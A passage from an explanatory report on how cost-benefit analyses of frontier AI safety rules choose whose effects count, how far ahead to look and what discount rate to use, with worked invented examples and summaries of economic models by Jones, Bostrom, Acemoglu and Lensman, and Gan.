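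Whittington and MacRae suggest that a wider circle of experts, or experts working with politicians, should decide who has standing, and they admit that some cases have no solution. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tried to settle particular cases from the values on which the method itself rests. In practice, analysts usually count the whole society, or at least a country's legal citizens. According to Dobes, in *A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis*, this seems to be because these people pay for the project through their taxes. That reasoning suits a bridge better than a frontier AI rule, because developers and their customers pay most of the rule's cost, and many of those customers live abroad.

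### What American agencies must count

Circular A-4 sets out whose gains and losses US federal agencies count. The 2003 version told agencies to focus on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents of the United States". Agencies had to report any effects abroad separately (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). A federal assessment of a frontier AI safety rule could therefore mention a cyberattack prevented in Brazil, but not include it in the main total.

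The 2023 version went further, though not as far as its critics sometimes implied. It still focused mainly on citizens and residents, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell pointed out, and took a global view only in some cases. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* lists the effects that the 2023 version treated as relevant: those on American strategic interests, those on Americans living abroad and, in some cases, those on foreigners living abroad. The consultancy KPMG gives one such case, in which effects on foreigners stand in for effects on Americans. This could help when damage abroad harms Americans through trade and nobody can measure that harm directly.

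In 2025, President Trump ordered the 2003 circular reinstated, according to the Federal Register, so agencies should be following it in late 2026. But the EPA wrote the third edition of its guidelines under the 2023 version, and refers readers to that version on when to count people abroad.

The EPA's guidelines also explain why analysts rarely worried about whether to count effects on foreigners. Most domestic rules affect other countries very little, so ignoring those effects leaves out almost nothing. The exceptions are rules that protect a global public good, which benefits people everywhere whether or not they pay for it. A stable climate is the usual example, and the main dispute about standing in American regulation arose over it.

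### The precedent of carbon

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and most of that damage happens outside the country that emits it. In 2010 the Obama administration set up a working group to estimate the global damage per ton, and its estimates ranged from $5 to $65. American agencies then used the global figure to assess rules whose costs fell mainly on Americans.

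Viscusi and Gayer (2016), in *Resisting Abuses of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, objected that only 7 to 23 percent of these climate benefits went to Americans, so counting everyone made the benefits 4.4 to 14.3 times as large as counting only Americans. They argued that this conflicted with the 2003 circular and with the traditional practice of counting benefits only for the jurisdiction that bears the cost.

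Viscusi and Gayer considered two defenses of the global figure. The first was that if the United States counts damage abroad and cuts its emissions, other countries may reciprocate, which benefits Americans. They thought some reciprocity was likely, but saw no evidence that it was large enough to justify the global figure. A domestic rule does not bind other countries, and each country has a reason to let others pay. The second was altruism, since Americans may care about floods in other countries. But people usually pay less to protect others than to protect themselves, so altruism would justify giving harm to foreigners only a fraction of the weight given to harm to Americans.

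The case for a global count is that damage to a foreigner is as real as damage to an American, and an analysis that ignores it gives that person a weight of zero. An essay from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, calls a domestic-only count hard to defend on purely economic grounds. It also presents the political case for one, that elected officials should serve the people who elected them. It concludes that the choice depends on values rather than science, so it is unsurprising when the choice changes with the administration.

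A small change to the cost-benefit formula can express all of these positions. Leaving time aside,

Net benefit = Σᵢ wᵢ (Bᵢ − Cᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of person i. A domestic analysis sets w at 1 for residents and 0 for everyone else, while a global one sets it at 1 for all. Altruism, as Viscusi and Gayer understand it, puts foreigners somewhere in between.

The dispute over whether to count foreigners affected actual verdicts less than its intensity suggests. For one set of fuel-economy standards, the EPA estimated benefits of $444 billion and costs of $192 billion. Leaving out foreigners reduces the climate benefits from $46.4 billion to between $3.2 billion and $10.7 billion, but total benefits still exceed costs by more than $200 billion. Savings to car buyers made up 87 percent of the benefits, by the EPA's estimate. Viscusi and Gayer also rejected counting these savings, because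 they doubted that buyers needed protection from their own choices. Without them, the rule's costs exceed its benefits even when climate benefits to foreigners are included.

A global count can also make a rule look worse. Analysts value a prevented death by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. The Mercatus essay puts this at about $11 million for Americans and roughly $2 million for the world as a whole, because the world is poorer on average. A rule that prevents 50 deaths, all in the United States, is therefore worth $550 million in a domestic count and $100 million in a global one. If the rule also saves people in other countries, the domestic count leaves them out but assigns a higher value to each American saved. The global total is lower whenever Americans make up more than about 18 percent of the people saved.

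Mercatus argues that anyone who counts global benefits must also value each life at the world average. That follows only if every life must be given the same value and that value must be the average. An analyst could also use $11 million for everyone, or a different figure for each country. Using $11 million would greatly increase the estimated benefits of a global rule. Using country-specific figures would assign a low official value to the lives of people in poor countries, which few governments would want to publish.

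### Hosts and importers

Frontier AI resembles carbon emissions in that its developers are in a few countries, while its users and possible victims are everywhere. Nobody has estimated what share of the harm would fall on the countries that host developers, and that share must differ by type of harm. A model that helps criminals rob American banks mostly hurts Americans, whereas an engineered pandemic would spread worldwide.

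The share of losses that falls on residents matters a great deal for break-even analysis. With all victims counted, the $200 million rule in the earlier example had to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.02 percentage points to break even. If only 7 to 23 percent of the loss falls on residents, as with carbon, the rule must cut that chance by 0.09 to 0.29 points to break even in a domestic analysis. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, the rule would have to remove almost all of it at a 23 percent share, and it could not break even at a 7 percent share.

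In the invented example below, one country hosts all the developers and another imports their models. Both countries consider the same two rules, one basic and one strict, and the developers would apply either rule to the models they sell in both countries.

| Invented figures, $ million | Host country | Importing country | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule: harm prevented | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Basic rule: compliance cost | 70 | 5 | 75 |
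| Basic rule: loss from delay | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Basic rule: net benefit** | **−45** | **+70** | **+25** |
| Strict rule: harm prevented | 35 | 110 | 145 |
| Strict rule: compliance cost | 140 | 5 | 145 |
| Strict rule: loss from delay | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Strict rule: net benefit** | **−115** | **+75** | **−40** |

If each government counts only its own residents, the host rejects the basic rule, which would benefit the two countries overall, and the importer prefers the strict rule, which would leave them worse off overall. Each analysis is correct for the people it counts. The host would accept the basic rule if it gave foreigners a weight of at least 0.65. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, an American agency in the host's position would put −45 in the main total and report the foreign +70 separately, so a careful reader could see the conflict.

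It is hard to know which country bears a cost. Suppose the developers recover half of their $70 million through higher prices, their customers buy as much as before, and three quarters of those customers live in the importing country. About $26 million of the cost then moves abroad. If investors in the importing country also own 40 percent of the developers, another $14 million moves abroad. The host's loss from the basic rule shrinks from $45 million to about $5 million and the importer's gain falls from $70 million to about $30 million, while the total for both stays at $25 million. The EPA's guidelines mention foreign shareholders as one difficulty in counting only domestic effects, and the agency usually counts a regulated plant's costs regardless of who owns it. That is simpler, but for frontier developers it could make a rule look much more expensive to the host's residents than it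 is.

The importer's position is also weaker than it appears in the table, because a developer can refuse to sell there. If the importer's residents get $1 billion a year more from these models than they would from the alternatives, a 7 percent chance of losing access cancels the whole gain from the basic rule. Even a strictly domestic analysis should include this risk, because the loss would fall on residents.

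American states are in a similar position toward one another. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, which makes New York and Illinois importers. Of the three, only Illinois requires developers to pay for outside audits. The EU, which also imports most of its frontier models, has a code of practice that requires outside evaluation, with exceptions. This pattern fits the example, but four laws are weak evidence. New York's decision to drop its requirement for outside evaluation counts against the pattern, as does California's decision to legislate first despite facing the highest compliance costs.

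California's influence on the other two states is also some evidence for reciprocity, at least within one country. A host that expects others to copy its rule can reasonably count the protection its own residents will get from those copies. It should also count the possibility that the rule sends business to developers in countries that don't copy it.

### Residents whom an analysis can miss

Cost-benefit assessments often leave out even some of a country's own residents, because analysts collect figures from developers and their customers, and some of the people affected are neither.

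The most important group is people harmed by a product they never used. A hospital patient whose operation is canceled after an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have heard of the AI model involved. Its price reflects what buyers will pay for safety, but not what this patient would pay. Laufer and colleagues' model of a developer and an adapter, in which companies invest in safety because buyers want it, leaves out such people. Consultations can miss them too, because future victims don't know they will be harmed and so have little reason to write in.

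Small firms that build on a frontier model have no duties under most frontier laws, but they can still face higher prices or contracts that pass on some of the developer's paperwork. The EPA tells analysts to consider the markets for substitutes for the regulated good and for products that use it. If these markets work well, the effects on them cancel out in the total, and the analyst can assess only the regulated market. The effects may not cancel when there are few sellers or when the product harms outsiders, and both are true of frontier AI. The analyst must still avoid counting the same money twice. If a developer spends $10 million on tests and recovers $4 million from small firms, the total cost is $10 million, not $14 million.

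Open-source maintainers, who look after free software that others build on, are easy to miss because many are unpaid. Suppose a rule leads companies to ask 50,000 of these volunteers for security documents, and each spends ten hours a year on them. At the €32 an hour that Renda and colleagues used, this time is worth €16 million a year, but no company's compliance budget includes it. Maintainers also lose if a developer stops publishing its model weights, and a market study would record no lost sales because the weights were free. But a rule that makes attacks on software rarer could save maintainers a lot of work.

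Competitors can gain from a rule they don't have to follow. If customers move from a covered developer to a smaller rival and $20 million of profit moves with them, the country loses nothing, provided the rival is equally good and its owners are residents. If the rival is foreign, a domestic analysis records a $20 million loss, while a global analysis records none.

### What the total hides

Even when an assessment counts everyone, its total does not show who gains and who loses. The first two columns below compare a full rule, which covers small firms, with one that exempts them. The third combines the full rule with a tax on the people it protects from fraud, and the money goes to the small firms.

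| Invented figures, $ million | Full rule | Small firms exempt | Full rule plus tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Small firms | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| Users who wait for models | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| People spared from fraud | +70 | +51 | +55 |
| **Total** | **+10** | **+6** | **+10** |

A cost-benefit analysis favors the full rule, but a legislator who worries about small firms may prefer the exemption. A modest extra weight on those firms' losses would justify that choice, because the exemption comes out ahead once a dollar lost by a small firm counts as more than about $1.27. Whittington and MacRae list such weights among the problems of standing. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 gave agencies an optional method for accounting for distribution in their estimates, and the 2025 order to revoke that version applied to this method as well.

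The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that the government should deal with unfair effects only through the tax system, and the third column illustrates their argument. In that column, the small firms do as well as under the exemption and the people spared from fraud do better, so making the rule itself less efficient seems wasteful.

Richard Revesz replied to them in a 2018 article, *Regulation and Distribution*. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he accepts that rules should normally maximize net benefits but argues that the tax solution does not work in practice. Redistribution through taxes needs a new law, which a deadlocked Congress is unlikely to pass. Money is also a poor remedy for some harms. When a rule leaves one neighborhood exposed to toxic pollution, the tax authority can't identify everyone the pollution made ill,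 and much of their suffering has no price.

If an AI safety rule makes banks harder to attack and criminals turn to pensioners instead, total losses may fall while the remaining losses hit people who can least afford them. A tax credit to compensate pensioners would mostly go to people who hadn't been defrauded. It would be better to change the rule so that it protects pensioners as well.

Revesz would limit such corrections to unusually large inequities. OIRA, a White House office, would define "unusually large", and a permanent group of officials from several agencies would then choose a remedy. They could change the rule or, more often, use existing funds to help the people who lose from it, as the Obama administration did for coal workers. According to the review, Revesz does not say how large an inequity must be to qualify, and a president who can redirect emergency funds to miners might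 also redirect them to a border wall.

His argument about deadlock applies to agencies, which can write rules but can't set taxes. The American frontier laws so far are state statutes, and a state legislature worried about small firms can vote to compensate them in the same session, so Kaplow and Shavell's position is stronger there. It is weaker in the EU, whose lawmakers can regulate AI models across 27 countries but have no income tax they could use to compensate those who lose.

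## How far into the future does the assessment look?

How much a future harm counts depends on three separate choices by the analyst: the time horizon, the discount rate, and whether people not yet born have standing. Someone who complains that an assessment ignores the future could be objecting to any of them.

Suppose a frontier AI rule prevents a disaster in 2076 that would kill 1,000 people, of whom 600 are alive today. At $10 million per life, the rule's benefit in that year is $10 billion. An analyst who stops counting in 2056 records no benefit. One who continues to 2076 but counts only people alive today records $6 billion before discounting. One who counts everyone and discounts at 2 percent a year records $3.7 billion.

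### The official discount rates

OMB treats the inflation-adjusted return on long-term government debt as a good measure of the discount rate. A loss of $1 billion in 50 years is worth $372 million today at a discount rate of 2 percent, and only $34 million at 7 percent.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 uses two discount rates, and agencies normally show results at both. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, 3 percent applies to effects on consumption and 7 percent to effects on investment. The 2023 version replaced them with 2 percent. Bergeson & Campbell point out that OMB reached this figure by almost the same method as in 2003, with newer data, so the change mostly reflected lower returns on government debt rather than a new view of what we owe later generations.

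*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB withdrew the 2023 version in February 2025, so the 3 and 7 percent rates apply again. The newer rates in OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) apply to decisions such as whether to lease or buy, not to regulations.

The UK and the EU use discount rates between the American extremes. In the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to assessing policies, the standard rate is 3.5 percent for the first 30 years and lower after that. The rate for risks to health and life starts at 1.5 percent. The European Commission's 2023 guidance on impact assessment recommends 3 percent.

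One reason to lower the discount rate over time is that nobody knows future interest rates. Suppose 2 percent and 7 percent are equally likely to be right. The average present value of our $1 billion loss is then $203 million, which corresponds to a single rate of about 3.2 percent. For a loss in 200 years, the same method gives 2.4 percent, because the 7 percent case adds almost nothing to the average.

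### People not yet born

An assessment can count two groups of people who don't exist yet. Some will be born whether or not the rule passes, and a disaster would harm them as it would anyone else. Others will never be born if a catastrophe kills everyone first. Counting harm to the first group is fairly uncontroversial, but philosophers disagree about whether never being born is a loss to anybody.

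Winter and colleagues, who wanted the 2023 circular to cover unlikely catastrophes, also asked OMB to set a minimum time horizon and to list future generations among the groups whose gains and losses agencies report. They suggested a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm. Discounting rests partly on the idea that money saved today can earn a return and pay for more later, but that reasoning doesn't apply to losses that no amount of money can restore.

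The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell object that a zero discount rate can lead governments to postpone protection. If a life saved in 2126 counts as much as one saved now, and invested money grows in the meantime, it always looks better to invest and save more lives later. The objection is weaker for extinction, because a government that waits too long will have nobody left to protect.

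Winter and colleagues praise the UK for including the risk of catastrophe in its discount rate. But this raises the rate and makes future benefits count for less, because a disaster might wipe them out. That makes sense for a railway, but for a rule meant to prevent the disaster, the danger would become a reason to give protection less weight. The analyst should instead take that risk out of the discount rate and estimate it directly, with and without the rule.

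### Why the horizon is hard to set for frontier AI

An analyst assessing a railway can assume that it will still carry trains in 30 years, but frontier AI changes too quickly for that kind of assumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If that continued for ten years, spending would grow about a millionfold, which is impossible, so growth must eventually slow. An analyst has no good way of knowing when it will slow, or what the models will be able to do by then.

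Costs and benefits also arrive at different times. Developers start paying for staff and tests as soon as a rule takes effect, while the worst harm it prevents might come next year or decades from now. Suppose the rule from the earlier examples, which costs $200 million a year, runs for ten years and prevents an expected $3 billion of harm in year eight. Over all ten years, its net benefit is $764 million at a 2 percent discount rate and $341 million at 7 percent. An analyst who counts only the first five years finds a net loss of at least $820 million at either rate.

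In that example, the horizon matters more than the discount rate. The same is likely to be true of any harm that comes soon:

| When a $1 billion loss occurs | Value today at 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | $961 million | $943 million | $873 million |
| In 10 years | $820 million | $744 million | $508 million |
| In 50 years | $372 million | $228 million | $34 million |

The long dispute over discount rates in climate policy matters less for frontier AI if the main danger lies within the next decade, but just as much if the danger develops more slowly, for instance if people gradually hand over control of important institutions to AI systems.

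### What people alive today would pay

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much people alive today should be willing to spend to avoid extinction, even if they care nothing about later generations. The paper is part of the framework behind the earlier comparison with airbags, and Jones wrote it before his leave at Anthropic.

His argument starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies assign to preventing a death. Platypus Economics, economist Justin Wolfers's newsletter, explains where such a figure comes from. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they pay $10 million and, on average, save one life. By the same logic, a person should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. This is more than annual US economic output per person, about $85,000. If the danger is 20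 years away, the payment spread over that time comes to roughly 5 percent of output a year.

This would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk. Jones allows for this with a formula in which s is the share of income a society should spend:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones uses a cautious figure of 0.01, sets the risk at 1 percent, and values a person's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8 percent.

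In the full model, extinction either happens or doesn't at the end of a ten-year period. The chance is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. A whole year's economic output would remove half of that removable part. With these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

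| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

In the last row, the future generation is as large as today's population. Each of its lives is worth twice the remaining life of an average American today, because a newborn has more years ahead. This triples what is at stake but less than doubles the optimal spending, because each extra dollar reduces risk by less than the one before.

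Jones uses a discount rate of about 1 percent a year. Raising it to 7 percent in his equation, while holding the value of a life constant, lowers optimal spending from 15.8 to about 9.6 percent of GDP, which is still far more than any country spends.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. When only people alive today count, optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP and is at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations. In a third of them it is zero, usually because the risk is tiny or spending barely reduces it. Counting one future generation raises the average to 18.4 percent and cuts the share of simulations with no spending to 15 percent. Excluding people not yet born therefore changes the result most where the case for spending is already weak.

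The model is weakest on effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety work removes. Speaking of his results in general, Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. The model also concerns total spending on measures that work, so it doesn't support a rule that costs little but achieves nothing. An assessment of a particular rule would still have to show how much risk that rule removes.

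### Is the present generation enough?

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a related argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* As Jones summarizes it, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on preventing catastrophes even if it gives future generations no weight. They argue against the idea that only longtermists, who think the far future should matter a great deal in today's decisions, have reason to support such spending.

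A reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance that everyone in the United States dies would save about 340,000 lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. A government that counts only its living residents should therefore be willing to pay a great deal for a program that achieves this, without first deciding what it owes to people who don't exist yet.

One objection is that this stretches the value of a life well beyond the evidence for it. In Wolfers's example, people pay $100 out of their income to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000. Jones applies the same value to a risk of 1 in 100, a thousand times larger. Most people could not pay $100,000 to avoid that risk, and a country could not pay $10 million for each of its residents. The objection is reasonable but weakens the argument less than one might expect. Halving the value of a life in Jones's model still leaves spending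 at 8.3 percent of GDP, and a 0.1-point cut in risk is closer to the risks economists use to derive that value.

Supporters of the argument accept that it justifies prevention only up to the point where the next dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety for people alive today. Whether to spend more than that depends on whether future people count.

### The lives and income that delay costs

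In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If safety requires slowing development, people also lose the benefits AI would have brought during the delay. Jones examined this tradeoff in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

Wolfers gives the example of an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer, but there would be a one-in-three chance that nobody had survived. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much extra income improves people's lives. If every 10 percent rise in income improves life by the same amount, however rich people already are, the risk is worth taking in the model. If the benefits of wealth level off, even a small risk of extinction can outweigh them. But if AI also cures diseases,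 the gains include extra years of life, which don't lose their value as quickly as extra goods, so much larger risks can be worth taking.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, takes this last possibility furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) might prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease.

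His simplest calculation supposes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would hold their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If the technology would extend life by only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent. These limits only compare launching now with never launching, and Bostrom then asks how long it would be worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. In his model, the best delay is

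t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. With his death rates, it gives these delays in years:

| Risk at the start | Safety work cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
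|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

The longest delays are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If it makes little progress, waiting leads to more deaths and brings almost no benefit, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

Discounting usually lengthens the optimal delay in Bostrom's models, because most of the extra years of life are centuries away and get little weight. If life after a successful launch would also be much better, discounting shortens the delay, because an impatient person wants that better life sooner. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to test, so he tends to favor quick development followed by a pause of months or a few years before full release. On this view, a rule that delays early research would do worse than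 one that delays deployment, even if both delays were equally long.

The formula probably overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 years left to live. But 170,000 deaths a day among 8 billion people is less than 0.8 percent a year, since most people are young and their deaths are decades away. The current death rate is the better guide for a decision about waiting a few years. With a 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress, using that rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less once we allow for the aging of today's population.

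In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Critics objected online that this choice determines the answer before the modeling starts. They also argued that living people care about the future of humanity, so an analysis limited to their interests should include that concern. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the restricted view as a whole, and that it is worth working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. In the paper, he says that his results don't support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm.

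Bostrom and Jones both leave future generations out of their main calculations, yet Bostrom finds that high risks can be worth taking, while Jones finds that society should spend heavily to reduce a low risk. These results are compatible because Jones measures what safety costs in money, while Bostrom counts the lives lost during a delay. A rule that makes developers spend more on safety without slowing them down could be justified under both analyses. So an assessment that excludes people not yet born may favor more safety or less, depending on whether the rule delays life-saving technology.

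### When it pays to wait and learn

For Bostrom, delay is useful because it gives safety work time to make the technology less dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives a different reason to wait: people may learn whether the technology is dangerous before they come to depend on it.

In their model, each sector of the economy can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes a hidden danger less likely, so it is best for the least dangerous sectors to switch first and the others to follow. For a sector where both technologies are equally suitable, the rule is to switch once

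N − O > p × h × [O ÷ (r − g₀) + (d − 1)N ÷ (r − g₁)]

N and O are the yearly output of the new and old technologies, and g₁ and g₀ are their growth rates. The yearly chance of disaster, given what people know so far, is p. The chance that the sector can't switch back is h, the damage is d times the new technology's output, and r is the discount rate. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching, and the right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology.

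Suppose the new technology starts out 20 percent more productive, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous. If it is, the disaster comes at a rate of 10 percent a year, and a sector has an even chance of being unable to switch back. The old technology grows by 1 percent a year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. The best times to switch are then:

| Damage, as a multiple of the new technology's output | New technology grows 3% a year | Grows 4% a year |
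|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| 3 | Year 13 | Year 16 |

Faster progress is a reason to wait longer before adopting a new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and that when most of its value lies in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of the total.

Raising the discount rate from 5 to 7 percent moves the earliest switch in the table from year 6 to about year 2.5, because damage that lasts forever then counts for much less. If the sector could never switch back, as is roughly the case with open-weight models, the same switch would move to year 11.

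In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. If governments can't tailor taxes, they can still do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Most frontier AI laws instead place duties on the developer and leave adoption to its customers.

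The argument depends on people learning about the danger even if they hardly use the technology, which Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity. If the dangers show up mainly in use, people learn much less by waiting. Gan cites a 2025 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, which finds that learning through adoption generally favors faster adoption. Delay can also do more harm than the government intended. Gans (2024) mentions a study of medical implants, in which patents fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. Anyone who counts the value of waiting in an assessment should explain what people will learn in the meantime and how.

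### Safety research without delay

Unlike the other models, Gan's 2026 model includes the choice of where a developer gets the computing power for extra safety research. The developer can take it from customers, who then get less service, or from research on making models more capable, in which case every later model is delayed.

The model covers an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. At the start, the developer uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. The risk of catastrophe, defined as humans permanently losing control of AI, grows with the time spent at each level of capability and with each step to a higher level. Safety research adds to knowledge that reduces all later risk, so it is more useful early on.

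A regulator tries to make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the developer.

If customers supply all the extra computing power and the developer uses more of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. In a version that starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Neither version delays any new capability, and each result is within one percentage point of that from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research.

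Gan calls these figures conditional on his assumptions rather than estimates. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match a judgment from the same example, which he interprets to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 percent. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well. If it works badly, the same sacrifice by customers will reduce the risk much less.

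The second version is not independent evidence either, because Gan keeps the same proportional effect of a pause. As expected, the accumulated risk falls by nearly half in both versions. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, that one developer obeys the rule, and that the regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which Gan acknowledges is difficult.

The results suggest that more safety need not mean later models, but they are less stable on who should give up computing power. Taking it from customers costs less if they will get most of what capability research frees up once the 18 months are over. If customers get less than about 64 percent of all computing power at that point, it costs less to slow capability research as well.

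Gan measures lost services in units of his own rather than in money, so his model can't show whether customers lose more than the added safety is worth. Someone could also make the loss look small or large by choosing the time horizon. The services customers give up are 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, but less than 0.4 percent of what they would have received over five years, because services grow so quickly.

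## Do boundary choices decide the verdict?

The earlier examples mostly changed one boundary at a time, but an analyst has to set all of them, and together these choices can move the result from positive to negative and back. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a government proposes a rule requiring frontier developers to test and secure their models before release.

Compliance costs $200 million a year, and delay costs users another $600 million. The rule prevents $150 million of harm from released products and $100 million from internal use. Without the rule, there is a 0.1 percent chance each year of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. The rule cuts that chance by a tenth, which reduces the expected loss by $1 billion a year.

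| What the analyst counts | Net benefit, $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Compliance costs and harm from released products | −50 |
| Adds harm from internal use | +50 |
| Adds delay | −550 |
| Adds catastrophe | +450 |
| Counts the same effects, but only on the country's residents | −90 |

In the last row, residents pay all the compliance costs and bear 40 percent of the delay costs. They get 40 percent of the protection from ordinary harm and 25 percent of the protection from catastrophe. Their benefits total $350 million and their costs total $440 million.

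The sign changes at every step, although the estimates stay the same. An opponent of the rule could stop at the third row and a supporter at the fourth, and both would have their arithmetic right. In the dispute over the EU's AI Act, for example, most of the gap between the two think tanks' figures of €31 billion and €2.4 billion came from which systems each counted.

The table slightly exaggerates how often the verdict changes, because that depends on the order of the rows. If the analyst adds catastrophe before delay, the result rises from +50 to +1,050 and then drops to +450, without falling below zero again. A fairer check is to try every combination. If the analyst counts everyone, always includes compliance costs, and can include or leave out each of the other four effects, there are 16 possible totals. Nine are positive, including all eight that count catastrophe, and seven are negative.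 Internal use changes the verdict in only one case, when the analyst counts released products but leaves out both delay and catastrophe. The choices therefore differ greatly in importance, and in this example most of the argument should be about catastrophe.

### If the protection comes later

The same rule looks different if models will not be capable of causing the catastrophe for another five years. The yearly result is then −$550 million in years one to five and +$450 million from year six. Adding up the years gives these totals:

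| Time horizon | Total at 3%, $ million | Total at 7%, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −741 | −940 |
| 20 years | +2,115 | +667 |

The verdict here depends on the time horizon, not the discount rate. The total turns positive in year 13 at a 3 percent rate and in year 16 at 7 percent, so the choice between these rates changes the verdict only if the analysis stops after 13, 14 or 15 years.

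Because the benefit comes late, the government could also wait and impose the rule in year six, an option neither column includes. Waiting would avoid five years of losses and raise the 20-year total at 3 percent from $2,115 million to $4,634 million. An analyst who compares the rule only with having no rule will miss this option. The higher total assumes that officials can tell when year six has come and that the rule works as soon as it starts. If developers need several years of practice before their tests are any good, waiting would give up some of the protection.

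### When every boundary gives the same answer

A verdict is robust if the same side, benefits or costs, is larger under every defensible boundary, meaning one the analyst could justify without knowing which result it gives. Analysts can test this without trying every boundary. If a rule passes when they count every cost and only the benefits that nobody disputes, it will also pass under any wider list of benefits. To show that a rule fails robustly, they count every benefit and only the undisputed costs. When people also disagree about standing, or whose costs and benefits count, the analyst has to repeat both calculations for each group that might be included.

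The verdict on the invented rule depends on which costs and benefits are counted. The worldwide result is −$650 million if the assessment includes all the costs but only the avoided harm from released products, and +$1,050 million if it includes all the benefits but only compliance costs.

A real US rule, developed in the early 1980s to set how quickly refiners had to take lead out of gasoline, did much better. Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, report that the final analysis put the costs at less than $2 billion and the largest benefit, lower blood pressure in adults, at more than $18 billion. Children's health and schooling added almost $2 billion. Lower emissions added about $600 million, because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters with the wrong fuel. Drivers would also save about $3 billion on maintenance, because lead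 wore out spark plugs and exhaust systems.

| Benefits counted | Total, $ billion | More than the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | About 23.6 | Yes |
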